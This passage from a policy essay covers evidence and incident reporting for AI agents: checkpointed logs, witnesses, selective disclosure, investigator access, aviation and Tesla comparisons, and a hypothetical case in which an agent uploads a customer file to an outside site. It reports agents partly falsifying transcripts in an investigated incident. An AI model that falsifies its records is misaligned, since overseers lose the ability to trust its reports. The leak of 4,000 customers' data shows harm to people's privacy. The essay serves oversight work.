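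Sealing a record doesn't preserve its contents, so if the firm deletes a prompt, the remaining hash can only be used to verify somebody else's copy. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the AI Act's six-month minimum retention period may run out before anyone recognises an attack carried out in small steps. The duty to preserve evidence for litigation often begins too late as well. In American federal courts, it generally begins when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so a firm that deleted its logs in week five under a routine policy would usually not have breached it.

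Officials may also trust a sealed log too much, because they may take "verified" to mean "true". The Hugging Face case, in which agents partly falsified transcripts, shows the danger. METR still learned a great deal by comparing transcripts with the agents' message board, so noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* goes too far in heading a section "The transcript is not evidence". A better remedy than dismissing transcripts is to require every report to state which actions the recorder covered, when it was out of service, who could write to it, and which entries a separate record confirms.

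Independent records would therefore make it easier to check reports about agents that deployers run themselves, but would help much less in uncovering hidden incidents.

### Filing a checkpoint first and entries later

A company rarely knows within a day which parts of its log matter to an incident, so it could send the authority a checkpoint of the whole log with its first notice. The authority could then detect later changes to any entry it is shown, including entries that nobody had read when the notice was sent. The checkpoint wouldn't reveal any entries. The company could disclose them individually as the investigation proceeds, with proofs that each was in the log when the checkpoint was made.

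The company could still edit the log before filing, and only an older checkpoint held by a witness would reveal the change. The first notice should therefore name the witnesses, and the authority should get copies of the checkpoints directly from them.

The authority should also choose which entries it sees. If the agent made three uploads and the firm disclosed only one, the proof for that entry would be valid, but the authority would still have a false impression. It should instead ask for every entry between 14:00 and 14:10. Each proof also shows an entry's position in the log, so if the firm supplies entries 8,310 to 8,420 without a gap, the authority knows that the firm has withheld nothing it logged in that range.

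Some entries mix facts the authority needs with details it doesn't, such as a password in an upload command. The firm can hash each field separately, using a different random number for each, and combine the results into the entry's hash. It can then reveal the time and destination but withhold the command, and the authority can still see that a field is missing. The firm has to set this up before the incident, because the authority can't verify part of an entry that was hashed as a whole.

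Selective disclosure is the best way to protect personal data and trade secrets in incident reports, but it doesn't protect them completely. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who targets a company solely to force it to disclose secrets in a mandatory report. Publishing only totals may not prevent leaks either. If an authority published the combined losses reported by six firms, and an attacker had invented five of those reports, the attacker could subtract the invented losses to find the sixth firm's loss.

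*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* suggests dividing information by its use. The public would learn whether the company had suspended access, who was investigating and when to expect news. Officials and independent evaluators would get much more information, and the authority would restrict any details that could help somebody repeat the attack. In the billing case, customers would need to know which of their details had left the firm, but they would not need the process log.

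Small firms would spend more on paying someone to install the recorder, protect it and answer an authority's questions than on storage. A firm with 20 agent sessions a day, each with 457 tool calls and 512 bytes per logged action, would produce less than 1 GB in six months, though full copies of model traffic would take more. A law could reasonably require a small firm to have a separate account for its agents, system logs on another machine and one outside witness, and require gateways and inspecting proxies only for riskier work. Trade associations or insurers could run the witnesses.

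### Protecting reporters and evidence

Companies will report sooner if a report doesn't automatically lead to punishment. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the EU's aviation Regulation 376/2014, which combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes the names of those involved and generally protects people who report honest mistakes. In the United States, a pilot who tells NASA about an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator.

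A similar rule for agents could reduce or waive fines for a firm that reported promptly, filed a checkpoint and kept its evidence. It shouldn't cover deliberate or reckless conduct, or stop customers from claiming compensation, because a careless firm could then escape all consequences by reporting. The protection would be especially useful for near misses, which few current laws require firms to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries and includes near misses among the events worth learning from.

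Affected parties should be able to report incidents too. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes accepting reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups as well as companies. This would partly make up for vendors' weak detection of incidents, since an authority that heard from an affected party could contact the vendor without waiting for it to search its own logs.

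A duty to preserve evidence would have to begin with the first notice of an incident, whoever gives it, and cover every company that might hold a record. Vendors that delete data after 30 days would need to keep data from the sessions concerned. In the billing case, the duty would have begun two weeks too late to save the standard copy of the conversation. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping records longer from the start when an agent can make purchases or help with financial decisions. They accept that investigators may never get a full picture of incidents at customers whose contracts forbid the vendor from storing anything.

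### Investigators with their own access

Logs alone are not enough for an investigator to work out why a model misbehaved. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that researchers who looked closely at alarming model behaviour have mostly found harmless explanations, so a bad action alone doesn't show a bad motive. To test the possible explanations, the investigator usually has to run the model again under slightly different conditions.

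In July 2026, METR proposed giving independent researchers this kind of access after serious incidents. According to The Decoder, they would be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the deepest investigations, the developer would retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also suggests quick, narrow ones to establish basic facts.

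All of this still depends on the vendor's consent. On 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood Research. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes lawyers Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who argue that no US agency has both the authority and expertise to investigate such an incident. They propose a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and can compel companies to hand over evidence. The new body would act only after clearly defined events, and the law would protect certain confidential information.

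Some lawmakers and policy groups are moving in this direction. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November on a proposal in Congress. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a framework that the Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme, designed for Utah.

Compulsory access would help explain incidents inside vendors more than deployers' records would, but those records would still be useful. A legal order can't recover an entry that the vendor's software never wrote. An investigator who already had the billing firm's logs could ask the vendor for one session and one block of encrypted reasoning, and would notice if the vendor's answer didn't match the logs.

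### Flight recorders and crash data

People often compare agents' logs to an aircraft's black box. Annex 13 to the convention that created ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, sets international rules for how countries investigate aircraft accidents. Under these rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators get unrestricted access to the wreckage and flight recorders, and the rules limit the release of cockpit recordings.

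Flight recorders show why automatic recording is worthwhile. They run on every flight, so nobody has to predict which one will crash. Regulators set the minimum that recorders must store, so an airline can't leave out an inconvenient measurement. But an air crash is hard to overlook, and the recorder is usually in the wreckage. By contrast, nobody noticed the billing upload for six weeks, and the evidence was spread across the firm, the vendor and a website. Investigators also know in advance which measurements matter on an aircraft, but this is harder to know for an agent, which can do almost anything that a computer can.

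Even flight recorders can lose evidence. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the crew landed safely, but the cockpit voice recorder held only two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off before it recorded over the event. Aviation offers a better model for investigators' rights than for the design of an agent's log.

Cars are a closer comparison because their makers write the recording software and often receive the data. In April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot hit and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo in Florida. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", including what its cameras had detected, and then marked its own copy for deletion. For years, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it didn't have the snapshot.

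The Florida Highway Patrol had kept the car's Autopilot computer. In 2024, a hacker working for the victims' lawyers searched a copy of its memory and found the snapshot within minutes. The hacker also found confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash. Tesla then said the data had been on its servers after all, although one of its engineers testified that somebody had probably deleted the server's copy. The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but ordered the company to pay the cost of recovering it. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and liable for $243 million.

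*Benavides v. Tesla* is good evidence for keeping a second copy of records outside the maker's control. The victims didn't have to prove that Tesla was dishonest, because the Highway Patrol's copy was useful whether Tesla had hidden the data or simply failed to find it. The confirmation of receipt worked somewhat like a checkpoint because it proved that Tesla had once held the snapshot. Tesla also argued that the snapshot helped its own defence by showing that the driver had time to react.

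The case is weaker evidence for using records that the vendor doesn't write, because Tesla's own software created both copies. The lawyers also needed someone with rare skills. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman says extracting such data from its proprietary format is possible but "super painful". The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and the same recovery would no longer work.

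Deployers could face the same difficulty with an encrypted block of reasoning or a transcript in an undocumented format. American rules already address part of the problem for cars. A carmaker that installs a standard crash recorder, which stores measurements such as speed and braking, must ensure that a tool for reading it is commercially available. A reporting law could require vendors to document their log formats and give customers a way to read transcripts after an incident.

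### The billing upload in three reports

Suppose that, in week six, a customer complains about a scam call from someone who knew the customer's exact balance. At 11:00 on Monday, the firm finds the upload command in its gateway log. In addition to the 72-hour report, a hypothetical agent-incident law requires a short notice after 24 hours and a fuller report after 15 days.

| Deadline | What the firm reports | What it files as evidence | What it doesn't know |
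|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | An agent apparently sent customer data to csv-check.example six weeks ago; the firm has blocked its agents from unfamiliar sites | Checkpoint of the whole log, names of the witnesses | Which data left, and whether anyone else has it |
| 72 hours | The file was customers.csv, with the names, addresses and balances of 4,000 customers; the firm is informing them | Gateway, endpoint and proxy entries for 14:00 to 14:10, with proofs; hash of that day's backup | Why the agent chose the site; whether the scam is connected |
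| 15 days | The full trajectory; an engineer had switched off approval for network commands; the logs show no similar uploads, but the endpoint monitor was out of service for three hours in one week | The whole session without personal details, approval settings, the vendor's answers | Whether anyone downloaded the file; whether an upload took place during the outage |

On Monday afternoon, the firm asks the vendor and the website to preserve their records. It waits for the website's reply before asking for customers.csv to be deleted, because deleting the file might also destroy evidence of who had downloaded it. The website's operator replies that it keeps access logs for only 30 days, so the entries for the upload and any downloads in the following days are gone.

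After the 72-hour report, the authority obtains the 14:10 checkpoint from a witness and confirms that nobody has changed the upload entry since that afternoon. The hash of the uploaded file matches that of the backup. The authority then asks for the vendor's transcript of the session, which contains the same command. Since the firm and the vendor kept these records separately, the authority can accept the firm's account of the upload with some confidence.

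The vendor also decrypts the reasoning block that the firm had saved. In it, the agent described customers.csv as test data, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that it misunderstood what the file was. The vendor won't say whether other customers' agents have made the same mistake, but under the imagined law, the authority can ask the vendor directly. The firm deals with the causes it controls by giving its agents a sample file with invented customers and requiring approval for uploads. Neither its records nor the vendor's can show how the scammer learned the customer's balance.
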